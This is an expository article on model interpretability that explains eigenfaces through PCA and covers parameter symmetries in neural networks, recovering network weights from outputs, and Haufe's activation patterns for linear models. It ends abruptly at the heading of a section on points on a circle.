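# Why black-box prediction models are hard to interpret, and why eigenfaces do not explain face images

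## Readable models, images as lists of numbers, and how eigenfaces are computed

A black-box model is a prediction model that anyone with the file can run, but whose inner numbers do not show a person why it gave a particular answer. Deep neural networks are the usual example. A deep network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that improve the predictions, but it does not require any weight to have a meaning a person can understand.

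When a model is hard to interpret, people often look for a simpler summary of the data instead. A common choice is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. When the data are photographs of faces, a computer can display each direction as a picture, called an eigenface. Eigenfaces look more like an explanation than a file of weights does, but whether they are one depends on what makes a model readable.

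### A regression of house prices

Suppose an estate agent fits a linear regression to past sales and gets

price = 50,000 + 2,000 × floor area − 500 × age

with the price in pounds, the area in square metres and the age in years. A house of 100 square metres that is 20 years old comes out at £240,000. The 2,000 is a number of pounds per square metre: if two houses are equally old and one has an extra square metre, the model prices that one £2,000 higher. The 500 is a number of pounds per year. Each coefficient has a unit and a meaning because its column has one. Floor area is floor area in every row of the table.

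Even a linear model has to be interpreted with care. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that its weights can change with the choice of columns. His example is the association between vaccination and flu risk, which may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Likewise, if the agent adds a column for the number of bedrooms, the coefficient on floor area becomes a comparison between houses with the same number of bedrooms, and will probably change.

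Breiman (2001) described a related problem in *Statistical Modeling*. With 30 candidate variables there are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses agree on the facts but give different accounts of what happened. So a coefficient can be a poor guide to what drives prices even when it is clear which variable it multiplies.

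### What a pixel lacks

A greyscale photograph 256 pixels on a side is a list of 65,536 brightness values. The agent can fit a linear regression to such lists to predict, for example, how broadly a person is smiling, and the result will have 65,536 coefficients, one for each pixel. Pixel (40, 60) might be part of an eye in one photograph, part of a cheek in the next, and wallpaper in a third where the sitter leaned over. Its coefficient applies to a fixed place in the frame, but what appears there changes from picture to picture. If the camera moves slightly to the left, nearly every coefficient multiplies a different bit of the face, even though the smile is the same.

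One way to make a model of tabular data readable is to make it sparse, which means keeping only a few nonzero coefficients. This does not work for images. Rudin (2018), who strongly advocates sparse models for tabular data, wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". A smile detector that used only five pixels would be about as short as the house-price equation, but a reader would still have no idea what it detected.

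Text and heart recordings have the same property. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is a token, the second token of "The bank raised its rates" is "bank", and the second token of "Yesterday the bank raised its rates" is "the". A weight tied to position two would apply to both. In a heart recording, the 300th sample may fall on the peak of a beat for one patient and on the flat stretch between beats for another, simply because the recordings started at different moments in the heartbeat.

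There are exceptions when the data are aligned before the analysis, so that each position has a consistent meaning. If a power company stores each day's electricity demand as 24 hourly values starting at midnight, the tenth value is always for the hour after nine in the morning, and a coefficient on it is about as readable as one on floor area. Portrait photographers who centre the face in the frame align the images only roughly, so a pixel near the middle will usually show some part of a nose, but not the same part in every image.

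Lipton argues that deep networks have an advantage over linear models here because they tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which are "intuitively meaningful", while linear models often need heavily engineered columns to perform as well. He has a point about whole inputs, since a photograph or a sentence means something to a person, whereas a table of hand-built statistics may not. But first-layer weights multiply single coordinates of the photograph, which need not mean anything on their own.

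### What people want from an explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want different things. Some want to be able to read its parameters, such as the £2,000 per square metre. Lipton calls this decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. He adds that the inputs must then be individually interpretable, which excludes models with "highly engineered or anonymous features". By that standard, a pixel is close to an anonymous feature, although it is not engineered.

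Others would settle for being able to predict what the model will do. Lipton's strict version of this, simulatability, requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. A model's size matters more here than its type. A linear model with enough columns, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Whether people can use a model this way is partly an empirical question, and researchers have run experiments on it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), for instance, participants predicted the prices of New York City apartments, ten in a training phase and twelve in a testing phase.

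Scientists, however, usually want to know the factors behind the data. Breiman pictured nature as a box that takes in inputs and produces responses, and he separated predicting the responses from learning how nature connects them to the inputs. He warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and that they hold for nature only if the model imitates nature well. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman’s “Statistical Modeling”*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalled that on first reading he took Breiman to be separating models that describe data from causal or structural models, which describe the process that generated the data.

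A model can satisfy one of these wishes and fail another. Lipton repeats a well-known case in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate in the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk would have been dangerously wrong. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have taken away the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

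Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model to account for its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that a second model can match the first model's outputs while using entirely different inputs. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the journalists' model could have depended on race even if COMPAS did so only through those correlations. She prefers to call such a second model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

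PCA uses only the data, not any network trained on it. So at best, eigenfaces could reveal the factors behind a set of photographs, but not how a particular network uses those factors.

### Is opacity a price worth paying?

Breiman advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, because the goal "is not interpretability, but accurate information". He compared single decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that a judge or doctor can follow, with random forests, in which many trees grown with some randomness vote on the answer. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, the single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and the forest 3.4%. On diabetes data the gap was small, 25.3% against 24.2%. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

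His best evidence for the last claim comes from 155 hepatitis patients with 19 recorded variables. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error of 17.4%, and variables 7 and 11 stood out in its coefficients. A forest had an error of 12.3%. To find out which variables mattered to the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Variables 12 and 17 mattered most. A forest given only variable 12, or only variable 17, still had an error of 14.3%. A logistic regression given only 7 and 11 had an error of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that every patient survives (20.6%). The more readable model had therefore led to the wrong variables. This is one small data set with 32 deaths, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

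Rudin argues against giving up readability for accuracy in high-stakes decisions. She says that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns, once the analyst has prepared the data properly. When she and her colleagues worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed data set differed in performance by at most 1%. They made larger gains by reading the results and correcting the data. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input. Rudin also draws the opposite conclusion from Breiman's Rashomon effect, arguing that if many different models are nearly equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read. She thinks such models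 might therefore exist in many fields, but concedes that finding them can be computationally hard.

Lipton declines to answer the question until "interpretable" is defined. But he warns against giving up predictive power too easily, because choosing a transparent model may gain doctors' trust in the short term and hold back better care in the long term.

Much of the disagreement between Breiman and Rudin is about data in tables, and there Rudin fairly objects to judging all readable models by CART, the 1984 algorithm that produced Breiman's single trees. But one of Breiman's data sets consists of images of handwritten postcode digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. The single tree had an error of 17.1% on them and the forest 6.2%. The tree's readability hardly made up for its higher error, because its questions concern the brightness of individual pixels, and a person can follow every step without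 learning what distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

Rudin accepts that images need a different idea of interpretability. She proposes a network with an extra layer at the end that compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, such as a bird's head with a sparrow's head. The network chooses the class with the greatest weighted sum of resemblances, so the comparisons are part of the computation. She reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. People can examine image patches instead of pixels, but the resemblance scores still come from the ordinary deep layers below.

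### Manifolds

Almost every possible list of 65,536 brightness values looks like static when displayed as an image. Face images occupy a tiny part of the space of all such lists. *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (Turk and Pentland, 1991) starts from the observation that face images resemble one another in overall configuration, so they "will not be randomly distributed in this huge image space".

Face images may form a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved set of few dimensions inside a space of many. The Earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, since latitude and longitude are enough to specify any place on it. If we photograph one head under steady light at every angle as it turns from left to right, the angle alone determines each photograph. The photographs therefore lie along a curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold in a space of 65,536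 dimensions. If we also move a lamp along a track, the photographs form a two-dimensional sheet, because the lamp's position is a second number that can vary.

Turk and Pentland then inferred that a subspace of fairly low dimension can describe the faces. A subspace is flat, like a line, a plane, or their equivalent in more dimensions. Flatness is an additional assumption. For example, one number is enough to specify a point on a circle, but no straight line contains the circle.

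### Principal component analysis, step by step

PCA finds the flat subspace that best fits n data points x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of d numbers. It first computes their mean x̄ and subtracts it from every point to get the centred points φᵢ = xᵢ − x̄. For photographs of faces, x̄ is an average face and φᵢ is the difference between photograph i and that average.

Next, form the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

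which is a table with d rows and d columns. The entry in row j and column k is positive if pixels j and k tend to be brighter than usual in the same photographs, and negative if one tends to be bright when the other is dark. The entries on the diagonal are the variances of the individual pixels.

Now choose a direction, in the form of a vector u of length one. The position of φᵢ along that direction is uᵀφᵢ, so the variance of the data along it is

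(1/n) Σᵢ (uᵀφᵢ)² = uᵀCu

The first principal component is the u that makes this as large as possible. To find it while holding the length of u at one, set the derivative of uᵀCu − λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero, which gives

Cu = λu

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of C, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ shows that the variance along u equals λ, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second component, which maximises the variance among all directions perpendicular to the first, is the eigenvector with the next-largest eigenvalue. The remaining components follow in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

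To describe a data point x with r components, project it onto each of them and keep the r resulting weights:

wₖ = uₖᵀ(x − x̄)

To get an approximation of x back from the weights, add the components up again:

x̂ = x̄ + w₁u₁ + … + wᵣuᵣ

Cunningham and Ghahramani (2014), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction*, note that Karl Pearson formulated principal component analysis in 1901 as minimising the squared error between each point x and its projection x̂, while modern treatments usually maximise variance. The two are equivalent by Pythagoras' theorem, because the squared length of a centred point equals the squared length of its projection plus the squared error. Because this total is fixed, maximising one part minimises the other.

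For example, the four two-pixel images (13, 13), (7, 7), (11, 9) and (9, 11) have mean (10, 10). Each pixel has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4. The first component is (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 9, and the second is (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1. The first component therefore accounts for 90% of the variance, and it is easy to interpret as the overall brightness of the image. If we keep only that component, we reconstruct (13, 13) exactly, but (11, 9) becomes (10, 10) and loses the contrast between its pixels. The squared error averaged over the four images is 1, which is the eigenvalue of the component we dropped.

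### From components to eigenfaces

Turk and Pentland, at the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted a system that could recognise faces in nearly real time. Lawrence Sirovich and Michael Kirby had already used PCA to compress pictures of faces, and Turk and Pentland reasoned that if a few weights were enough to rebuild a face, they might also be enough to identify it.

The obstacle was the size of the covariance matrix. Their images were 128 pixels on a side, so d = 16,384 and the d × d covariance matrix has more than 268 million entries. They considered finding its eigenvectors intractable. But their typical training set held only 16 photographs, one for each person, which allowed a shortcut.

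Put the 16 centred photographs side by side as the columns of a matrix A. Apart from the factor 1/n, which rescales the eigenvalues and leaves the eigenvectors alone, the large covariance matrix is AAᵀ. Multiply in the other order and AᵀA is a matrix of only 16 by 16, in which each entry is the dot product of two centred photographs. Suppose v is an eigenvector of the small matrix:

AᵀAv = λv

Multiply both sides by A from the left:

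AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av)

So Av is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue, and dividing it by √λ gives it length one. The shortcut is exact because any direction perpendicular to all 16 centred photographs has no variance, so the large matrix has no other components worth finding. At most 15 components have nonzero variance, because the centred photographs add up to zero and any one of them can be computed from the others.

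The eigenface Av is a weighted sum of the 16 centred photographs, some added and others subtracted. Each photograph is used whole, so the procedure never isolates a feature such as a nose.

In many of their tests, Turk and Pentland kept seven eigenfaces. For a new photograph, the system subtracts the average face, multiplies the result pixel by pixel with each eigenface, and adds up the products for each one, which gives seven weights. It then looks for the known person whose stored weights are nearest. If even those are too far away, it labels the face unknown. Any number of images can share the same seven weights, and most of those look nothing like a face. The system therefore also measures the distance between the photograph and its reconstruction from the weights, and rejects the photograph as a non-face if that distance is large. The procedure worked well when the lighting changed,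 but much less well when the size of the head changed.

### Why eigenfaces looked readable

Turk and Pentland state in their abstract that eigenfaces "do not necessarily correspond to features such as eyes, ears, and noses", and they repeat the point in the body and conclusion of the paper. The derivation gives no reason to expect such a correspondence, since a component has to have large variance and be perpendicular to the components before it, and neither condition involves anatomy. The method also does not separate the face from its background, which made up a significant part of the image used for classification in their experiments. They faded out the edges of each picture to reduce the background's influence.

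People still had understandable reasons to take the components for a readable summary. An eigenvector of the covariance matrix has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image, which resembles what Turk and Pentland called "a sort of ghostly face". They described it as a map of the variations between faces, because it departs from uniform grey wherever some facial feature differs among the training images. A viewer who sees a dark patch around the mouth is likely to think "mouth" or "beard". Turk and Pentland also called the eigenfaces "features", in the information-theory sense, but most readers will take the word to mean parts of a face, such as the nose.

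Comparison with neural networks also made eigenfaces seem readable. Turk and Pentland complained that the neural-network systems of their day tended to hide the relevant information in the weights, which made them hard to modify and evaluate. They then showed that a small linear network can carry out the eigenface projection, with the eigenfaces as weights that anyone could look at. Cunningham and Ghahramani attribute the popularity of linear projections in general partly to their simple geometric interpretation, as low-dimensional views of high-dimensional data, and to users' comfort that they do not invent or exaggerate many kinds of structure.

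The formula has the same form as the house-price equation. A face is the average face plus a multiple of eigenface 1 plus a multiple of eigenface 2, just as a price is a base price plus an amount per square metre. But floor area had a meaning before anyone ran the regression, while an eigenface gets whatever meaning it has from the covariance matrix. The covariance between pixel (40, 60) and any other pixel is an average over photographs in which pixel (40, 60) was sometimes part of an eye and sometimes part of a cheek.

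## Proofs about parameters: many settings, one function

Running PCA twice on the same photographs gives the same eigenfaces, except possibly for their signs, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal. Two neural networks, however, can have different weights and still give the same output for every possible input. A change to a model's parameters that leaves every output unchanged is called a parameter symmetry. If a weight can change in this way, its particular value cannot be the reason for a prediction.

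### Scaling and reordering

A common choice for the nonlinear function inside a network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit between input and output, and two weights:

y = 2 · ReLU(3x)

If x is 4, the hidden unit produces 12 and the output is 24. Now change the first weight to 6 and the second to 1. The hidden unit produces 24, and the output is still 24. If x is negative, both versions give zero. This works because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, so we can multiply the incoming weight by c and divide the outgoing weight by c. The pairs (3, 2), (6, 1) and (0.5, 12) all produce the same function, and only their product, 6, affects the output. (A negative c would not work, since ReLU(−3x) responds to negative inputs instead of positive ones.)

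Most hidden units also add a constant, called a bias, before the ReLU. The bias then has to grow by the same factor as the incoming weight, so 2 · ReLU(3x + 1) equals 1 · ReLU(6x + 2). Both graphs are flat until x = −1/3 and then rise with a slope of 6. Trying out inputs can reveal the corner and the slope, but not whether the file contains 3, 1 and 2 or 6, 2 and 1.

The house-price equation can also be rescaled without changing its predictions. If the estate agent records floor area in square feet instead of square metres, the coefficient drops from 2,000 to about 186. This misleads nobody, because the column heading gives the unit of measurement. The output of a hidden unit has no heading, and training does not have to give it a particular scale.

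The order of the hidden units is also arbitrary. The units in a layer of 512 can be listed in any order, provided each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. That gives 512! = 512 × 511 × … × 1 orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. "Unit 37" is therefore only a place in a list, and which unit ends up there depends partly on the random numbers from which training starts.

Before ReLU became popular, many networks used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Scaling fails for tanh, since tanh(2z) is not twice tanh(z). But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so we can reverse the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it without changing the network's output. With n hidden units, sign flips and reorderings together give 2ⁿ × n! settings that compute the same function.

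Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous units, the known symmetries account for every way in which two settings can produce the same function. A proof of this kind is called a completeness result. Superfluous units would allow other settings. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything, and if two units have identical incoming weights, the total of their outgoing weights can be split between them in any proportion. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2026), includes Sussmann's theorem among several completeness results and attributes a significant portion of the redundancy in modern networks to symmetries.

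### Image networks, language models and time series

Many image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a map of its responses, called a channel. Reordering the channels does not change the network's output if we reorder the matching weights in the next layer. Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard spread. As Zhao and colleagues note, the overall size of the weights just before this step has no effect on the output. Reordering channels and rescaling weights do not rearrange the weights within a filter, so its pattern of positive and negative weights is the same in every reordered or rescaled copy of the network.

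Language models have a larger freedom in their attention layers, which let the model use information from one token while processing another. Each attention layer contains several units called heads. A head multiplies each token's vector x by a matrix W_Q to get a short list of numbers called a query, and by a matrix W_K to get a list called a key. The score that determines how much token i draws on token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, up to a constant factor:

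score = (xᵢW_Q)(xⱼW_K)ᵀ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ

Only the product of the query and key matrices, W_Q W_Kᵀ, affects the scores. For any invertible matrix g, replacing W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K gᵀ therefore leaves the scores unchanged, because W_Q g⁻¹ g W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

For example, a head might have two numbers in each query and key. The first query number is large for pronouns and the first key number for names, while the second query number is large for verbs and the second key number for nouns. This head would be easy to describe. If we replace the two query numbers with (q₁ + q₂)/√2 and (q₁ − q₂)/√2, and do the same to the keys, the dot product is still q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, so every score is the same. But each query number now mixes pronouns with verbs, which makes the head harder to interpret. Training may produce this version instead of the first.

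If a token's vector has 512 numbers and a query has 64, the two matrices contain 65,536 weights, and the choice of g accounts for 64² = 4,096 degrees of freedom, or 6.25%. Zhao and colleagues list similar symmetries for the matrices that carry information out of a head. The heads can also appear in any order. Many recent language models rotate their queries and keys according to the token's position before taking the dot product. Those models have fewer symmetries because g must be compatible with the rotations.

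For time series, the standard example is the linear state-space model. It keeps a short list of numbers, the state h, and updates the state at each step with the latest input u:

hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Buₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

Suppose that u is the outdoor temperature each hour, y is electricity demand, and both are measured as departures from normal. Let the state have two numbers, with

A = [0.9, 0; 0, 0.5], B = [1; 1], C = [1, 1]

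where semicolons separate rows. If the temperature is one degree above normal for a single hour, demand is above normal by 2, 1.4 and 1.06 over the next three hours. Now describe the state in other coordinates by multiplying it by T = [1, 1; 0, 1]. The three matrices become

TAT⁻¹ = [0.9, −0.4; 0, 0.5], TB = [2; 1], CT⁻¹ = [1, 0]

and the response is again 2, 1.4 and 1.06. In the original version both state numbers contribute equally to demand. In the new version C contains a zero, and someone who read it alone might conclude that the second number has no bearing on demand. In fact it still affects demand an hour later, through the −0.4 in A.

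This works for any invertible T. The response k + 1 hours after a unit input is CAᵏB, and it stays the same because each T cancels with a T⁻¹ in CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)ᵏTB. The eigenvalues of A also stay the same, because if Av = λv, then TAT⁻¹(Tv) = λ(Tv). They are 0.9 and 0.5 in both versions, and they are easy to interpret. One part of the response fades by 10% an hour, and the other halves every hour.

### What an interpretation can be about

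An interpretation of a model's behaviour should hold for every parameter setting that gives the same behaviour. Otherwise it depends on which setting was saved. So meaning can belong only to quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged, such as the slope and corner of a ReLU unit's contribution, the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, or the eigenvalues of A. This rules out, for example, calling a hidden unit important because its incoming weights are large, or comparing unit 37 in one network with unit 37 in another.

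*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a page in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, draws a stronger conclusion. It compares neural networks with factor models, in which an analyst can rotate the factors without changing the fit. Shalizi argues that if networks have a similar rotation problem, nobody should interpret single units as representing specific features of the data. Unit 37 might represent Nonna Anna's face in one network, but an equivalent network might have no such unit, in which case the simple representation was a matter of luck.

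The argument holds for query and key numbers and for the state of a linear state-space model, where rotations and other mixtures change nothing. It is much weaker for a ReLU layer, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair as we did the queries, we get (0, √2), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the rotated network computes something else. Reordering and positive scaling move a Nonna Anna unit to another place in the list and make its response larger or smaller, but it remains a single unit. Shalizi makes his conclusion conditional on the rotation problem and expects nonlinear functions to complicate matters.

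A number can be meaningful even if it is not unique. A city's longitude depends on the choice of prime meridian, but the difference in longitude between two cities does not. Similarly, rescaling a ReLU unit changes its incoming weights but not the ratio between any two of them.

### Recovering a network from its outputs

If reordering and scaling are the only symmetries of a ReLU network, then its behaviour determines nearly everything about its weights. A network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs has 407,050 parameters, including biases. Scaling removes one degree of freedom for each hidden unit, so it removes 512 in all, or about an eighth of one per cent. The hidden units can be ordered in a huge number of ways, but reordering removes no degrees of freedom because it only produces separate weight settings that compute the same function.

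Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that one can often recover the weights in practice. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, which meet wherever some unit switches on or off. For a first-layer unit, the boundary between on and off is a straight line if the network has two inputs, or a flat sheet (a hyperplane) if it has more. A later unit's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one.

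Their algorithm can submit inputs and read outputs, but it cannot access the network's internals. It picks long lines through the input space and searches along each one for points where the slope of the output changes. It then finds more such points near each one and fits a hyperplane to them. Next, it checks whether the boundary formed by these points continues along the same hyperplane far away. If it does, the unit is in the first layer, and the hyperplane's equation gives the unit's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. For deeper layers, the algorithm follows a unit's boundary to where it crosses the boundary of a unit in the previous layer, and calculates the weight between the two units from how sharply the first boundary bends there.

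Rolnick and Körding tested the algorithm on small networks, some untrained, some trained on handwritten digits and some trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. In the second layer it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. Some of these could not be determined from the output, because the two units they connect are never active together and a slight change to the weight between them has no effect on the output.

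They also proved that the algorithm works for networks of any depth, apart from a negligible set, if the boundaries of every pair of connected units cross and no two neighbouring flat pieces are continuations of each other. The method fails if the network has pooling layers, which many image networks use to shrink their maps, or if noise is added to the outputs.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, asked whether reordering and scaling are the only symmetries. They considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two units in each hidden layer and a single output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network that shares its function only with its own reordered and rescaled copies, setting aside some degenerate networks. A unit in a later layer can also have a boundary that looks straight, so nobody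 can tell which layer the boundary came from. To solve this, they made every first-layer boundary start a chain of later boundaries, each bending at the one before. The chain is so long that its first member must belong to the first layer. Once the first layer is known, the same argument applies to the remaining layers.

This proof shows only that such networks exist. Phuong and Lampert suggest that trained networks may lack these long chains of boundaries, and that many more settings might produce nearly the same function than exactly the same one. The second possibility matters for interpretation because few people would care about a difference in the eighth decimal place of a prediction.

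Later results are mixed. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, which are parameter changes that preserve the function but are neither reorderings nor rescalings. In an extreme case, a unit is off for every input, and its bias can change a lot before the function does. Grigsby and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks*, showed that the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function varies across parameter space. Zhao and colleagues report that this number can differ even between two settings that produce the same function. They also cite experiments in which hidden symmetries became less likely as the input and the layers got wider, and more likely as the network got deeper.

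The survey reports a proof for a simplified version of attention without softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions. The only symmetries in this version are invertible matrices like g, their counterparts between layers, and an overall rescaling of the scores offset by an opposite rescaling of the information that the head passes on. The researchers behind the proof also conjecture that softmax removes the rescaling symmetry and leaves the others, and numerical checks support this.

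### Choosing one copy

If the symmetries of a model are known, an analyst can remove them by choosing one standard version of the equivalent parameter settings, called a canonical form. For a ReLU layer, we could rescale each unit so that the squares of its incoming weights sum to one, and then sort the units by bias. Every weight then has a single value unless two biases are equal. Rolnick and Körding rescaled and matched the units when they compared recovered weights with the true ones.

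But these definite values are no easier to interpret than the originals. Suppose a digit classifier in canonical form has a weight of 0.031 between pixel (14, 14) and its ninth hidden unit. The number is no longer arbitrary, but it still applies to a single pixel, and what that pixel shows changes from image to image. An attacker who recovers the whole network by Rolnick and Körding's method may understand it as little as its owner does. Standardising the weights also does not prevent units from responding to several unrelated features (polysemantic neurons).

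A canonical form can help when its numbers correspond to something a person already understands. In the electricity example, the version with a diagonal A has the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 as its diagonal entries, so a reader can see how quickly each part of the response fades. Explaining why demand should fade at those rates requires outside knowledge, for instance that buildings cool slowly.

### Unique weights that still mislead

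A linear regression has no hidden units to reorder or rescale, and it has one best set of weights as long as no input column is an exact linear combination of the others. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that even these weights can mislead readers about which inputs are related to the outcome.

They were concerned with brain recordings, in which researchers combine many channels (electrodes, for example) to work out what a person is seeing or doing. In their simplest example there are two channels:

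x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

x₁ and x₂ contain the same noise, such as a heartbeat. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves exactly the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, even though x₂ contains no signal and only helps the model cancel the noise in x₁.

The same could happen with photographs. A pixel at the corner of the mouth might get brighter both when a person smiles and when someone turns up a lamp, while a pixel on the forehead gets brighter only with the lamp. A model that predicts smiling should subtract the forehead pixel from the mouth pixel to remove the lamp's effect. This gives the forehead pixel a large weight, so a reader who took large weights as a sign of where smiles appear would wrongly conclude that smiling changes the forehead.

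In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the channel that is uninformative on its own looks even more important. Two classes differ in their average value of x₁ but not of x₂, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Alone, x₂ has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class, compared with 0.83 for x₁. The weighted combination reaches 0.92, so including x₂ improves the classifier.

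The second channel can also be a measurement from an earlier time. To detect the brain's response to a flash, the best method may be to subtract the activity before the flash from the activity after it. The activity before the flash then gets a large weight, although it cannot contain any response to the flash.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction. Let w be the weights, Σ the covariance matrix of the channels, and ŝ the model's estimate of the signal. The corrected numbers, which they call an activation pattern, are

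a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

In the first example, suppose the signal has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. Then x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and the covariance between them is 4, because they share the noise. The two entries of Σw are

5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The estimate is the signal itself, which has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). This result does not depend on the chosen variances. The second example also gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

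Each entry of the pattern is the average amount a channel rises when the estimated signal rises by one unit. So the pattern, unlike the weights, shows where the signal appears and how strongly. The weights specify how to combine the channels into an estimate. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut. The surgeon needs the pattern, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the weights. An engineer who wants to let a paralysed patient control a computer needs the weights.

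The pattern can also mislead someone who uses it to explain the model. If the second electrode came loose and recorded nothing, the estimate would become signal plus noise, so the model depends on x₂. Only the weights show this dependence, while the pattern's zero for x₂ might suggest that the model could do without that channel.

How much the difference matters depends on how strongly the channels share noise. Haufe and colleagues tested a harder case by simulating 100 data sets with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. They placed a signal in the two left-hand corners and a stronger distracting source in the two upper corners, then added random noise. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true layout of the signal, while the corrected patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

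The weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, were large and similar from one data set to the next, so they would have tested as significantly different from zero. Sparsity, which can make a table-based model readable, did not solve the problem either. Logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero scored 0.65, compared with 0.76 for a version that shrinks weights without favouring zeros. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model with few nonzero weights may extract a signal that is present in many channels, and that a model with many nonzero weights may extract one that is present in only a few.

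They also analysed five minutes of recordings from 59 electrodes on the head of a person sitting in a parked car with eyes closed. For each of five brain rhythms, they tested whether a single source in the brain could have produced the pattern. The best-fitting sources matched the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. They say that fitting sources to the weights is conceptually wrong, but they did it as a demonstration and got correlations between 0.27 and 0.56. The true layout is unknown in real recordings, so this test is less direct than the simulation, but the sources found from the patterns agree with earlier research on these rhythms.

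Weights and patterns are proportional if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances, since multiplying by Σ then only changes the overall scale. Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. Pixels in photographs are also correlated, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness.

The correction is still used. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, but keeps only the sizes of the corrected numbers, because their signs could depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* extends it to predictions built on a deep convolutional network, by computing the covariance between the prediction and the brightness of each point in a brain scan.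 Poorer scores on memory and cognitive tests were associated with larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. This finding shows which scans go with which predictions, but not how the network arrives at its predictions, because the calculation doesn't use the network's weights.

The correction leaves eigenfaces unchanged. If u is a principal component with eigenvalue λ, the estimate is a face's score on that component, its variance is λ, and Σu = λu, so the pattern is λu/λ = u. So a bright patch in an eigenface does mark pixels that get brighter, on average, as the score rises. But Haufe and colleagues warn that if a method separates the sources badly, the pattern will also include channels that belong to other sources. An eigenface's pattern shows where its score appears in the image, whether or not that score corresponds to anything that varies by itself in real faces, such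 as the angle of the head.

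## Proofs about curved data: what a flat subspace gets wrong

Photographs of a turning head lie along a curve, but principal components are straight directions. For simpler curves, we can work out exactly what goes wrong.

### Points on a circle

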